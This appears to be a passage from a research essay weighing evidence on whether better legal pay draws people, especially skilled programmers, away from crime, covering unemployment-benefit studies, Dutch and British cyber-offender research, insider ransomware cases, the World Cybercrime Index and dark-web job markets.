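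Who receives the money matters at least as much as when they receive it. Qualifying for the Brazilian benefit brought a worker about 2,100 reais on average and prevented 0.77 prosecutions per 1,000 workers, or roughly 2.7 million reais per prosecution prevented. That is too much to justify unemployment insurance by crime prevention alone. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith calculate that the American government saved about $49,000 for each young person it removed from the programme, but spent $41,000 of that on additional policing, court cases and imprisonment. They estimate that the crimes cost victims a further $85,600. Payments to people who are likely to offend can nearly cover their own cost, but most of the money paid to a broad population goes to people who would never have committed a crime.

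### What the studies test

The evidence is best on whether money matters to the person. The Brazilian, American and Liberian results all indicate that it does for people who have little of it. The Chicago trial does not support this for crimes that make money.

These studies cover only people who faced few barriers to getting the legal income. About three quarters of the Chicago students who got an offer took part, but all of them had applied, and nobody asked them for a degree, a work history or a clean record. In Brazil and the United States, the recipients were already in the benefit system. The studies don't show whether a self-taught hacker with a conviction could get through the hiring process at a security firm.

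There is some evidence on whether legal work replaces crime or is merely added to it. The Liberian men shifted hours from crime to legal work, though this doesn't show that they quit crime. The Americans who lost SSI tended to turn to either crime or legal work. Some of those who held steady jobs had a single charge for a money-making offence, but almost none had several. Crime was the more common response. Losing the benefit raised the likelihood of a charge for a money-making offence by 9.3 percentage points and the likelihood of earning at least $15,000 in a given year by 4.4 points. The scarcity of repeat charges among people with steady jobs doesn't show that the jobs prevented crime, because prison keeps people from working, a criminal record puts employers off, and the people who could hold a job may have been less inclined to offend in the first place.

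Almost no research has tested whether new offenders replace those who leave crime for legal work. If a Liberian miner went home to farm and his cousin took over the pit, the experiment would appear to succeed even though the amount of illegal mining stayed the same. The older regional studies are a little more informative, because a town's total includes crimes committed by replacements. Local crime falls when unemployment does, which would not happen if new offenders replaced everyone who left, so replacement is probably incomplete for ordinary crime. This is less reassuring for ransomware, because the replacement may live on another continent and not be counted in any local total.

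Something similar can happen with legal work. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *One Summer Chicago Plus* reports that the Chicago scheme has provided jobs to thousands of young people, and Heller warns that large programmes like this may leave fewer jobs for everyone else. Likewise, when a bounty budget or the number of places on a training scheme is fixed, giving more to some people leaves less for others.

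### From ordinary crime to computer crime

These effects probably run in the same direction for young, poor people who commit computer crime for money, but their sizes don't carry over, so it would be wrong to use 43% or 60% in an estimate of AI misuse.

Age is the best argument for applying these results to computer crime. In Brazil, losing a job increased crime most among younger men and those who had held the job only briefly, and unemployment insurance had no clear effect on crime among workers aged 30 or over. Many computer offenders are also young. But the researchers attribute the pattern to thin savings and small severance payments, which matter little to a teenager who lives with his parents and hacks for status.

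More surprisingly, a layoff in Brazil increased crime about as much among better-educated and higher-earning men as among the rest. This only partly answers the objection that skilled people are different. The men averaged only ten years of schooling and earned about twice the minimum wage, so the comparison is weak evidence about software engineers. It does suggest that skill doesn't make people less likely to turn to crime when they run out of money, which matters for a capable programmer in a town where nobody is hiring.

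Fraud is the closest offence to computer crime in these studies, and the evidence on it is mixed. Women who lost SSI faced about 150% more charges for fraud and forgery, mostly for bad cheques, retail fraud and identity theft, but the estimated effect for men and women together was close to zero. These offences also require little technical skill, so they resemble the work of a money mule or scammer more than that of a malware writer.

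Local job markets seem to shape the response, although the evidence is thin. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith estimate larger increases in charges in counties with high unemployment, but the difference from other counties could be due to chance. A shoplifter's legal and illegal options are both local. A programmer may depend on the local market for salaried work, but criminal groups can recruit them online from anywhere. A weak local economy could therefore increase the appeal of crime more for the programmer than for the shoplifter. Remote legal work would reduce that difference.

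Keeping people busy does not seem to be what reduced crime in Brazil, where benefit recipients worked less and offended less, or in Chicago, where violence fell mainly after the jobs ended. A common objection to applying these results to hackers, that a job leaves their evenings free for crime, is therefore weaker than it seems. The low risk of detection is a more serious problem. An employee who rents out malware under a false name is less likely to lose the job over it than one who steals from shops, and so has less reason to choose between the job and the crime.

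Crimes against victims in other countries are even harder to measure, because the crime figures from Brazil and the United States come from police and courts in the offender's own country. A programmer in Recife who loses his job and then encrypts the files of a Spanish hospital would appear in the Brazilian data only if investigators traced the attack to him and a Brazilian court opened a case. Even ordinary fraud made up only 3.7% of prosecutions in those data, according to Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio's *Supplement to “The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil”* (2022), and police caught the suspect in the act in only 1.7% of fraud cases, compared with 21.3% of drug-trafficking cases. A researcher who repeated the Brazilian study for hackers could find no effect of layoffs on computer crime even if the true effect were large.

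## Why people with computer skills commit crimes

The closest equivalent of the Brazilian study for hackers is *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018). The researchers matched police records with the national population register for every adult whom Dutch police suspected of a crime between 2000 and 2012, except 2010. About 870 were suspects in a cyber-dependent crime, most often breaking into a system or account, using methods that ranged from guessing a password to an advanced attack. More than 1.1 million were suspects in traditional crime, which in this study includes online fraud.

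### Jobs, families and hacking in the Netherlands

The researchers had no outside shock, such as a mass layoff, to study, so they compared each person with the same person in other years. For a man whom police suspected of hacking only in 2008, they checked whether he had a job on 1 January 2008 and at the start of each other year, then pooled many such comparisons. His intelligence and upbringing cannot explain the result, because they were the same in every year, but a gambling problem that led him both to lose his job and to commit crime could. The researchers also adjusted for the calendar year, because police became better at finding hackers over the period.

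The table shows how a person's odds of becoming a suspect in a given year change, compared with living alone, having no job or not studying. The 95% ranges are approximate and are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Circumstance | Cyber-dependent crime | 95% range | Traditional crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with a partner | −31% | −50% to −6% | −21% |
| Living with a partner and child | −46% | −61% to −25% | −19% |
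| Living with a child, no partner | +81% | +2% to +221% | +7% |
| Job outside IT | −10% | −28% to +12% | −7% |
| Job in IT | +14% | −30% to +84% | −11% |
| Studying a subject other than IT | +10% | −28% to +69% | −8% |
| Studying IT | +6% | −50% to +126% | −12% |

An estimate is conventionally considered statistically significant if its 95% range excludes zero. The three family estimates for cyber-dependent crime meet that standard, but none of the estimates for jobs or education do. The estimate for IT jobs is a 14% increase, but the true effect could be a substantial fall or a large rise. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on offenders' traits and motives, nevertheless repeats the 14% increase without this uncertainty.

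The evidence also doesn't establish that jobs restrain hackers less than they restrain burglars. The falls of 7% and 11% for traditional crime are well inside the ranges for hacking, and when Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues tested the difference directly, it was not significant. They give the direction of their estimates more weight than the test result justifies, because they had data on every known suspect in the country, not a sample. This is a good argument if the aim is only to describe those 870 people. But whether police catch a particular hacker in a given year is partly luck, and a few more or fewer cases could have reversed the direction.

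An IT job could make hacking more likely because it gives people knowledge and access to company systems, and because criminal groups sometimes approach IT workers for technical help. Police may also identify insiders more easily than strangers, which would raise the number of suspects in IT jobs without any rise in crime. The Dutch data do not include wages, so they cannot separate these effects from the effect of pay. The study therefore tests whether having a job matters, but provides little evidence on whether a better-paid job would.

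The results on family life are firmer. Living with a partner and child reduced hacking significantly more than it reduced traditional crime. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a partner to make no difference to hacking because even a partner in the same room may not know what is happening on the screen. The reason could be that people with families have more to lose, or that they spend less time alone at a computer. Some people may also move in with a partner because they are already settling down, in which case living together would not be the cause of the change. If the effect is real, a large part of what people stand to lose by hacking has nothing to do with income.

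### Status, curiosity and money

The Dutch study covers only adults, which is a serious omission for this kind of crime. According to Professional Security, the average age of suspects investigated by Britain's National Cyber Crime Unit in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in the National Crime Agency's drugs cases and 39 in its fraud cases. According to the same official report, 61% of hackers start before they are 16 (Out-Law News, 2017).

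The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on interviews with offenders and people on the fringes of crime. The main motives were the satisfaction of completing a challenge and a reputation among peers online. Money was a key incentive for some but not others, according to The Independent's *Teenagers require ‘very little skill’ to become cybercriminals, report reveals*. The agency warned that it had interviewed relatively few people.

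The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found much the same motives as the agency's earlier work. It judged with moderate confidence that recognition and a sense of belonging are "likely" (a probability of about 55% to 75%) to be key reasons why young people progress to worse offences. In a common pattern, an opponent in an online game knocks a boy offline by flooding his connection with traffic. The boy finds out how it was done, pays for the same tool and takes revenge. The agency's analysts examined the cases of 67 young people involved in such attacks, eight of whom went on to more serious computer crime.

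Legal pay can have almost no effect at this stage, because a 14-year-old cannot take a security job and earns nothing from the attack. He may also wrongly believe that the police have no interest in minor offences. Some users of these tools don't know they are breaking the law, although the agency's analysts call them "most" users in one passage and a minority in another. Youth diversion programmes try to provide lawful challenges and recognition, which would have to draw this group away from crime as wages do in the economic model.

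Dutch people suspected of computer crime, by contrast, rarely said they wanted to impress others. They almost never gave money as a motive either, and said curiosity and learning mattered most. These answers come from a survey of people whom police had once suspected of a crime, which Weulen Kranenbarg reports on in *Cyber-offenders versus traditional offenders*, a summary for the Confederation of European Probation (CEP). People may not like to tell a researcher that they were greedy or showing off, so the survey probably understates both motives.

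Weulen Kranenbarg still recommends helping offenders find jobs that use their skills, as long as they also get ethical guidance and close supervision. The reasoning is that the work would give them a legal way to satisfy their curiosity. If that is right, an interesting job with a modest salary might keep more of them from committing crimes than a dull job with a high salary.

Edwards and colleagues found support in the literature for many motives: money, revenge, power and recognition, curiosity, the challenge of defeating a security system, and the belief that the risk is low or that the act isn't wrong. They also describe much of the evidence as weak, since many studies surveyed students about minor or loosely defined offences. When Hyslip and Holt contacted about 59,000 account holders at attack-for-hire services in 2018, only 821 gave even partial answers. Asked to rate their own skill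 from 1 to 10, respondents most often chose 10, followed by 1.

The motives that researchers find depend heavily on whom they study. Broadhurst and colleagues examined known cases and found that individual offenders were less preoccupied with money than with ideology, technical challenge or revenge on a former employer. The profit motive was more apparent in organised groups. In 11 Dutch investigations that linked computer crime to organised crime, Odinot and colleagues found suspects who wanted to make money or pay off debts, and others who acted out of revenge, under coercion or as a hobby. Since organised groups run most of the ransomware trade, the share of damage done for money is probably larger than the share of offenders motivated by it. A survey that gives a teenager and a ransomware operator equal weight will therefore understate how much of the harm is done for money.

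### Tedious work and burnout

Much criminal work also doesn't fit the image of the hacker as a thrill-seeker. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues used interviews, forum posts and chat channels to study how the underground economy has changed. Offenders once built their own tools or learned to use ones they bought. Many now rent a complete service, such as a network of infected computers that will attack any target a customer names. These services need people to keep the servers running, answer complaints and launder the money.

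In *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, the researchers compare this work to a customer service or maintenance job. The staff learn few advanced skills and find it hard to gain the status that attracts people to hacking. Customers often pay quite small sums, so the staff probably earn little. The researchers conclude that people leave far more often because of burnout than because of arrest. Their material describes the work convincingly but is less suited to counting departures. In an interview quoted by Krebs on Security (2020), a former administrator of an attack-for-hire service said he lost all motivation after almost a year. "So I just left and went on with life," he said.

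If crime is boring, a smaller raise should be enough to divert people into legal work. In the earlier worked example, if tedium raises the programmer's distaste for crime from $8,000 to $13,000 a year, crime is worth only $17,000 and the programmer takes the $18,000 legal job without a raise. But junior security work can also be tedious, and then the advantage disappears.

Burnout also makes diversion schemes look better than they are. Suppose a scheme finds legal jobs for 100 support workers from criminal services, and 60 of them would have quit within the year anyway. The scheme has diverted at most 40 people, though its organisers will be tempted to report 100. Those 40 may also be easy to replace, since the work needs so little skill. According to Collier and colleagues, the dull work spurs a few people to learn to write attacks themselves. Diverting these few matters more, because they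 have the drive a security employer would want and do more harm if nobody hires them.

### What price people put on a crime

*Economic Incentives and Perceptions as Critical Factors for Understanding Insider Hacking Behavior*, by Amo, Sanders and colleagues, tried to measure how a person's legal pay changes the payment they would want for committing a crime, which surveys of motives don't show. The study used 523 undergraduates on information systems and data analytics courses. Each student imagined working in computer support at a hospital, with maxed-out credit cards and a large student loan. In the scenario, a friend at a media company asks for information about a famous patient. The researchers randomly assigned each student an imaginary salary of $30,000, $55,000 or $100,000 and asked what payment would persuade them to break medical-privacy law.

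Some amount of money would have persuaded 306 of the students, and the rest refused any sum. About 10% of all the students would have done it for less than $10,000, while about 20% wanted more than $1 million. The average price rose from $2.2 million at a salary of $30,000 to $3.3 million at a salary of $100,000. The economic model predicts that the price rises with salary, but more than tripling the salary raised the price by only half.

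Even this effect is uncertain. The difference between salary groups was significant when the researchers compared the price brackets students chose, but not when they converted the brackets to dollar averages. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between those averages about 9% of the time. The price was more strongly related to the perceived risk of getting caught (coefficient 0.31) than to salary (0.13). But 70 students named a price even though they thought they would almost certainly get caught.

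Students in the survey had nothing to gain or lose, so one who typed "$5 million" had not turned down a real offer of $50,000 from a friend. Their actual spending money made no difference to their answers. Amo and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had put themselves into the scenario, but it could also mean that the answers have little to do with how people behave when they need money. A smaller problem is that the scenario printed in the paper gives a salary of $60,000, which matches none of the three groups.

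The imagined crime also depends more on access to patient records than on skill, and the person committing it already has a job, so the survey is more relevant to corrupt employees than to outsiders choosing between a security firm and a ransomware group. Students who liked the idea of hacking for a government agency were also more willing to imagine hacking for money if they could not get caught. The researchers suggest that people may drift from one to the other. But a single survey cannot show whether people change over time, and a general liking for hacking would produce both answers.

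### Well-paid offenders

Crimes by security staff are harder to explain by a lack of well-paid legal work. Ryan Goldberg earned $214,000 a year managing responses to cyberattacks at the security company Sygnia, according to *How to trade your $214,000 cybersecurity job for a jail cell* (Anderson, 2025). Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked for another company, DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In 2023 the three men became affiliates of the BlackCat ransomware group and began attacking companies themselves. Their targets included a medical device maker, a drone manufacturer and a doctor's office (Claims Journal, 2025).

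Only the device maker paid, and the men received about $1.2 million of the $10 million they had demanded. They gave BlackCat's administrators 20% and split the rest three ways, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Equal shares would have been about $320,000 each, or a year and a half of Goldberg's salary. With the full $10 million, each man would have received nearly $2.7 million, or more than 12 years of Goldberg's salary. Goldberg told the FBI that he had wanted to pay off debts.

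Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison. Martino received 70 months because he had also sold BlackCat the negotiating positions of his employer's clients, and investigators seized $10 million of his assets. According to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, Martin became Martino's colleague only after the conspiracy had begun. Martin therefore seems to have taken a lawful job in the field alongside the crime rather than in place of it.

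Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a company that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies, and it paid him over $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025. During those years he stole eight components of the company's tools and sold them to a Russian exploit broker under contracts worth up to $4 million, of which he collected about $1.3 million. He was sentenced to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

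Williams told the court that he had been suffering from burnout, depression and financial difficulties. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* recounts from the court filings that prosecutors blamed any money trouble on his taste for luxury. He had spent more than $718,000 on holidays. He also had reason to think he would not be caught. He could see all activity on the company's secure network, and when the FBI warned Trenchant of a leak, the company put him in charge of its internal inquiry.

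These cases show that a good salary is not always enough to prevent computer crime, but they don't show that salaries have no effect. Reporters and prosecutors only hear about the employees who offended, who are a tiny part of a large workforce. We cannot tell from a handful of convictions whether employees would have offended more often if they had been out of work. Counting undetected offenders would raise the number, but we would still need to compare it with offending among similar people who lack such jobs.

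The cases also support the condition that money matters to the person. All four men acted for money, and two said they were short of it. But legal income did not displace crime. An employee who thinks the risk of getting caught is tiny has little reason to refuse an extra $320,000, and a $20,000 raise would hardly change that.

Their jobs also helped them commit the crimes. Martino had confidential information to sell, and Williams could steal attacks that his colleagues had built. These cases fit the Dutch researchers' explanation for their IT-job estimate, but they cannot confirm the estimate. British analysts think that people who offend through their work are usually opportunists and are unlikely to have sought the job in order to offend. Putting more hackers into security jobs could therefore create some crimes while preventing others, especially if employers give new staff broad access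 with little supervision.

### Whom better pay could move

The evidence suggests that different groups respond very differently to the same legal offer. The ratings below are inferences, because no researcher has measured how each group responds to pay.

| Type of offender | Main attraction of the crime | Likely effect of better legal pay |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who attack rivals or show off | Status, belonging, revenge | Very small until they are old enough to work |
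| People who break into systems out of curiosity | Challenge and learning | Small; the interest of the work probably matters more |
| Support staff of criminal services | Some income and a hope of status | Moderate, but many would quit anyway and are easy to replace |
| Skilled people with few legal openings | A living | Probably the largest |
| Security staff who abuse their skills or access | Money on top of a good salary | Small; supervision and the risk of arrest probably matter more |
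| Top earners in criminal groups | Sums that no employer would match | Very small |
| People with a grievance or a political cause | Revenge or protest | Close to none |

Nobody knows how many offenders belong to each type, and the numbers would be a poor guide to policy. If a country had 1,000 teenagers flooding each other's game connections and 20 people writing ransomware, the 20 would do most of the damage. People also change type as they get older. A boy who attacks rivals for fun at 14 may be selling attacks for a living at 22, when a legal salary could matter a great deal to him.

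The evidence is weakest for skilled people with few legal job options, for whom pay should matter most. Nearly all of it comes from rich countries, where security employers complain of staff shortages. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues cite the view that the most technically skilled offenders operate from outside the Netherlands, and the National Crime Agency found that the most sophisticated hacking forums are exclusively in Russian. Few of the people in these studies ever faced the choice that a good programmer faces in a city with no security employers.

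## Hacker labour markets in different regions

If legal income keeps skilled people out of crime, places with many good programmers and few good employers should produce more cybercrime than places where programmers earn well. People who investigate cybercrime often believe this happens. Experts interviewed for *On the Dynamics Behind Profit-Driven Cybercrime* (Paquet-Clouston and García, 2023) named a lack of legal economic opportunities and a lack of deterrents as two of the three influences that draw people in. These two conditions often occur in the same places.

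To test the belief that legal work keeps skilled people from crime, a researcher would need to know how many skilled people live in each region, what they can legally earn and how much crime they commit. Crime is the hardest of these to measure because offenders hide their locations.

### Where experts think the offenders are

The World Cybercrime Index is probably the best attempt to locate the offenders themselves. Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*. In 2021 they surveyed 92 people who had tracked cybercriminals for a living for at least five years. For each of five types of profit-driven crime, the experts could name up to five countries where the most significant offenders were based. They rated each country they named from 1 to 10 on the impact of its crime, its offenders' professionalism and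 their technical skill. A country's score for each type is its average rating, multiplied by the share of experts who named it and then by ten. If half the experts named a country and rated it 8 on average, it would score 40 out of 100.

The table gives the ten highest overall scores and the scores for four of the five types. "Technical products" covers malware and access to hacked systems, and "attacks" includes ransomware.

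| Country | Overall | Technical products | Attacks and extortion | Scams | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 58.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 21.7 | 41.6 |
| Ukraine | 36.4 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 11.2 | 31.3 |
| China | 27.9 | 40.2 | 24.2 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| United States | 25.0 | 27.6 | 17.7 | 22.7 | 26.6 |
| Nigeria | 21.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 52.2 | 14.9 |
| Romania | 14.8 | 17.8 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
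| North Korea | 10.6 | 8.7 | 25.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| United Kingdom | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 21.6 |
| Brazil | 8.9 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| India | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 12.8 | 3.0 |

These scores measure reputation among investigators rather than the number of offenders, and they are not adjusted for population. Russia scores about four times as high as Romania but has more than seven times as many people, and tiny Moldova ranks fifteenth. The rate per programmer would matter more than the national total for a theory about how many skilled people turn to crime.

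The experts may share blind spots too. Most joined through personal referrals, and the survey was only in English. Of those who gave their nationality, 66 came from Europe or North America, eight from Africa and three from South America. Bruce and colleagues found only a slight tendency to rate one's own country higher, and they note that the top countries match those in detailed case studies. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but the experts may have learned which countries to name from the same well-known cases.

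Even so, the experts named only 41 countries as significant sources of technical products, and a few of those received most of the nominations. Local job markets could not matter much if offenders were spread across the world in proportion to internet access. According to the University of Oxford's *World-first “Cybercrime Index” ranks countries by cybercrime threat level*, Federico Varese, one of the index's creators, thinks the ranking supports the view that cybercrime is "embedded within particular contexts".

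The ranking doesn't fit a simple version of the jobs theory, though. The United States pays programmers about as well as anywhere, yet it ranks fourth. India has a huge number of programmers on much lower pay, yet it scores only 4.5 for technical products. India's outsourcing industry, which gives programmers legal work for foreign clients, might explain its low score, but Belarus also had a substantial outsourcing industry and scores 11.9 with fewer than ten million people.

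### What the cross-country regressions find

Several researchers have used regressions to estimate how cybercrime varies with unemployment, income or skills across countries. Their results differ, probably mostly because they count different things as cybercrime.

Seo-Young Cho's *A Crime 2.0* (2016), the study closest to the theory, uses 2010 data from up to 28 European countries. It builds on the economist William Baumol's argument that a society's institutions determine whether talented people do productive or destructive work. A programmer can profit from starting a company if courts protect property and enforce contracts, but crime may offer a quicker return if they don't. Cho therefore expected digital skills to be associated with more cybercrime where the rule of law was weak.

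The results fit that prediction. In countries such as Italy and Greece, cybercrime rose with the share of people who had ever created a website. The association shrank as the rule of law improved and disappeared at about Finland's level. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 to 34 is closer to what legal ways to earn would change, but it had no significant effect on its own. In an extended model, graduate unemployment was associated with more cybercrime only in countries where at least 11.3% of people had created a website. That pattern was no longer statistically significant when Cho added more combinations of the same variables, which is not surprising with so few countries.

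The larger problem is that Cho's cybercrime figures count victims rather than offenders. The survey behind them asked people whether they had had any of six problems in the past year, including a virus infection and a child visiting an inappropriate website. Cho defends this by arguing that scammers tend to work locally because they need the local language. That is reasonable for some fraud, but a virus written in Kyiv can infect a computer in Athens. People who build websites may also spend more time online and meet more viruses, so their skills would predict victimisation even if none of them broke the law.

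*Socioeconomic Determinants of Cybercrime Costs* (Songsrirote, 2025) has a similar problem, because it measures costs where victims lose money rather than where criminals live. The study covers 33 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 2012 to 2023, and finds no significant relation between unemployment and the cost of cybercrime. It also finds higher costs in countries with less corruption, which would be an odd pattern for a measure of where criminals live. If a Romanian gang robs a German company, the study counts the loss in Germany and compares it with German unemployment, not Romanian.

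Other studies use technical traces that show where attacks are sent from. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2023) mapped more than 600 million internet addresses from a public blocklist of malicious sources. Unemployment and poverty did not help explain where the addresses were, so the main model leaves them out. Regions with higher incomes, more education and better internet infrastructure had more malicious addresses, while countries that controlled corruption better had fewer.

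Criminals hijack or rent well-connected computers, which are more common in rich regions, so this does not necessarily mean that prosperity breeds cybercrime. Chen and colleagues warn that the addresses may not show where the offenders live. Bruce and colleagues quote an example from the criminologist Alex Kigerl, in which an offender in Romania controls infected computers in the United States and sends victims links to fake sites in China. A map of addresses would place this crime in the United States and China, even though the offender is in Romania.

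The relationship between a country's wealth and its cybercrime also varies by type of crime. Kigerl (2021), in *Routine activity theory and malware, fraud, and spam at the national level*, sorted 871,146 spam emails from 2012 by type and traced them to 120 countries. Countries with a higher GDP sent more ordinary spam but fewer fraudulent emails, and GDP was not significantly related to emails that spread malware. The fraud result best fits the jobs theory. One possible reason for the difference is that bulk spam comes mostly from hijacked machines, while a person running an advance-fee scam has to answer the replies.

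The evidence on unemployment itself is no clearer. Al-Suwaidi, Nobanee and Jabeen (2018), in *Estimating Causes of Cyber Crime*, tested ten countries separately and found a significant relation between unemployment and cybercrime in India, the Netherlands, Spain, Canada and Japan, but not in the other five. They report the statistical significance of each result but not whether cybercrime rose or fell with unemployment, so even the significant results cannot support the theory. Their crime figures also range from bank fraud cases to complaints and data breaches, and each country had at most 18 years of data. They cite an earlier study by Kigerl of 132 countries, in which internet use was associated with more spam mainly where unemployment was high. Kigerl noted that unemployment might motivate offenders or just give people more time online.

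None of these studies can show whether better legal pay reduces offending. Their crime measures contain so little information about where offenders live that the studies could miss even a substantial effect, so their mostly null results for unemployment are only weak evidence against the theory. A better study would compare the number of offenders living in each place with what local programmers earn. Dark Reading's *Nigeria, Romania Ranked Among Top Cybercrime Havens* reports that the index's creators plan to compare their scores with GDP, inequality, internet access and corruption. That comparison would at least assign offenders to the right country. It may still be hard to separate the effect of pay from that of policing, because only about 15 countries score above 2.5 out of 100 and several of those are neighbours with similar histories.

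### Russia, Ukraine, Romania and Nigeria

Russia and Ukraine come closest to the situation the theory describes, in which skilled people have too few legal ways to earn. They have the two highest scores for technical products and for attacks, the crimes that need the most skill. But law enforcement may matter as much as the supply of legal jobs. Bruce and colleagues asked their experts to leave out crime by states, but they accept that some high-ranking countries may shelter offenders who steal for profit. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so a Russian who attacks only foreigners has little to fear while in Russia.

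In the earlier worked example, removing the 5% yearly chance of conviction means a legal employer has to pay $10,000 more a year to compete. A job programme therefore costs more per person diverted in a country that tolerates hackers than in one that prosecutes them. Ukraine's ranking may be out of date, because the survey ended four months before Russia's full-scale invasion, and the war has since changed both the job market and the kinds of hacking the authorities want.

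The best evidence on illegal pay in the region comes from the internal chats of the Conti ransomware group, which were leaked in early 2022 after the group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The chats show that Conti had managers, a personnel department and regular paydays. Most of the programmers, testers and other staff earned about $1,000 to $2,000 a month, probably close to the pay for an ordinary programming job in Russia. Conti also recruited through legitimate Russian job sites, and some recruits seem not to have known at first whom they were working for.

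A legal employer could match the $18,000 a year that a Conti employee earned, which is encouraging for diversion, but Conti could easily have raised that wage. In 2022 the FBI estimated that victims had paid the group more than $150 million, while a hundred employees on $1,500 a month would cost $1.8 million a year. If legal employers had started to hire its programmers away, Conti could have doubled everyone's pay with little effect on its profits. The payroll also leaves out the leaders and the affiliates who took a share of the ransoms, and a legal salary was never likely to draw them away.

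Romania differs mainly in its policing. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Dark Reading that the country had been cooperative when foreign police shut down criminal operations, though perhaps not very proactive. He attributed its cybercrime to a well-educated population and to ties with Ukraine, Russia and Moldova. Romanians have been able to work throughout the European Union for more than a decade, so a good programmer there has far better legal options than one in Moldova. Romania still ranks sixth on the list, which suggests that jobs and arrests are not enough to end a local criminal trade, although without earlier surveys we cannot tell whether it used to rank higher.

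Local ties may explain part of this. Two of the index's creators, Jonathan Lusthaus and Federico Varese, did fieldwork in Romania, where the town of Râmnicu Vâlcea had become notorious for online auction fraud. Chen and colleagues, citing them among others, write that cybercriminals can gain protection through corrupt local connections. A teenager in a town like Râmnicu Vâlcea may know several people who have made money from fraud and nobody who works in security. Raising security salaries in Bucharest would do little for that teenager unless someone also brought jobs, or at least introductions to employers, to the town.

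Nigeria is known mainly for scams, for which it scores 52.2, more than twice any other country's score. It scores only 7.9 for technical products. Chen and colleagues describe the "Yahoo Boys", young Nigerians who commit fraud by email, as mostly well-educated undergraduates with digital skills. They list high unemployment and a lack of legitimate opportunities among the causes, but also corruption, weak laws and a subculture that accepts the crime. This local tolerance makes legal work less attractive in a way that a wage comparison would miss. If friends admire a successful scammer more than a junior clerk, the clerk's job has to pay more than the fraud to compete.

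The experts rated the impact of Nigerian crime at 8.3 out of 10, almost the same as Ukraine's 8.4, but rated the offenders' technical skill at only 5.8, compared with 8.2 for Ukraine. People can therefore do a great deal of damage without being able to program, so a bug bounty or a job testing networks would reach very few of these offenders. A Yahoo Boy's skills are closest to those used in sales, customer service and marketing. Those jobs are plentiful in some countries but pay badly in most of them, and a Nigerian graduate may struggle to get one with a foreign employer.

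### Advertised pay for criminal work

The largest count of job advertisements in the wider market, beyond Conti, comes from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. In 2023 it reported finding about 200,000 job-related advertisements posted on 155 dark-web forums from January 2020 to June 2022. Typical pay for technical specialists ranged from about $1,300 to $4,000 a month, depending on the job, and the highest offer to a programmer was $20,000 a month. The lower end is close to Conti's wages. In San Francisco, $4,000 a month would tempt almost no competent programmer, but in much of the world it is several times the average wage. The same criminal offer can therefore be much more attractive in some places than in others, which is the strongest reason to expect legal pay to matter more in poor countries.

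However, advertised pay can understate what people earn because it leaves out bonuses and shares of the loot. It can also overstate earnings because it leaves out months without work and the risk that a criminal employer never pays, in which case a programmer can hardly go to court. A count of advertisements doesn't show how many jobs were filled, since one group can post the same vacancy on several forums. Kaspersky sells companies a service that monitors these forums, so it has a commercial interest in making the market look large.

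Some of the advertisements, like the résumés that Ivanti's security chief described, come from people looking for work. A résumé shows that someone is willing to consider criminal work, but not what legal offer they would have accepted instead or whether they are still applying for legal jobs.

### Workers who use both markets

Many tasks that criminals need done are legal in themselves, such as building websites, translating texts and managing servers, and the people who do them may not know what the work is for. Programmers in places with few employers can therefore take whatever paid work comes along, as a middle option between a regular job and a career in crime.

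Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues (2022), in *Entanglement*, studied three such people. They ran websites that offered altered versions of Android apps and were paid each time a visitor installed one. The apps contained malware that stole banking details, part of a network that infected nearly 800,000 Russian phones. The case also shows that Russian-speaking criminals do not always spare Russian victims. The three were amateurs who had trouble making money and tried every scheme they could find, legal or illegal. They also bought texts and images, sold website templates and gave advice on an ordinary public forum about internet marketing, where nothing they wrote hinted at a crime.

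The researchers then checked how many other members of the marketing forum also used cybercrime forums. They searched 38 cybercrime forums for the usernames of 21,726 people who had posted on the marketing forum in 2017 or 2018, and found 1,557 matches (7.2%). Some matches will be different people with the same username, but the researchers think they missed more people than they wrongly included, because many people use a different name on each forum. The search missed all three people in the case study.

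Most of the 1,557 had barely taken part in the cybercrime forums. Half had posted no more than about three comments there, and three quarters no more than about ten. On the marketing forum, they behaved almost exactly like everyone else. Paquet-Clouston and Vincendon (2025), in *Extending drift theory to cybercrime forum participation*, followed 105 digital workers on cybercrime forums and found similarly limited and sporadic activity. Much of what the workers wrote was harmless or ambiguous, and only a small fraction of them were consistently involved in crime.

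Posting on a cybercrime forum doesn't prove that someone broke the law. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, used a language model to sort about 121,000 opening posts from a large forum that leaked in 2016. About a quarter of the posts were openly criminal, 41% were ambiguous, and 30% were about things like photo editing or favourite films. The model agreed with human coders about 83% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, and people may commit crimes that they don't write about. But counting every member as an offender would badly overstate how many people there are to divert from crime.

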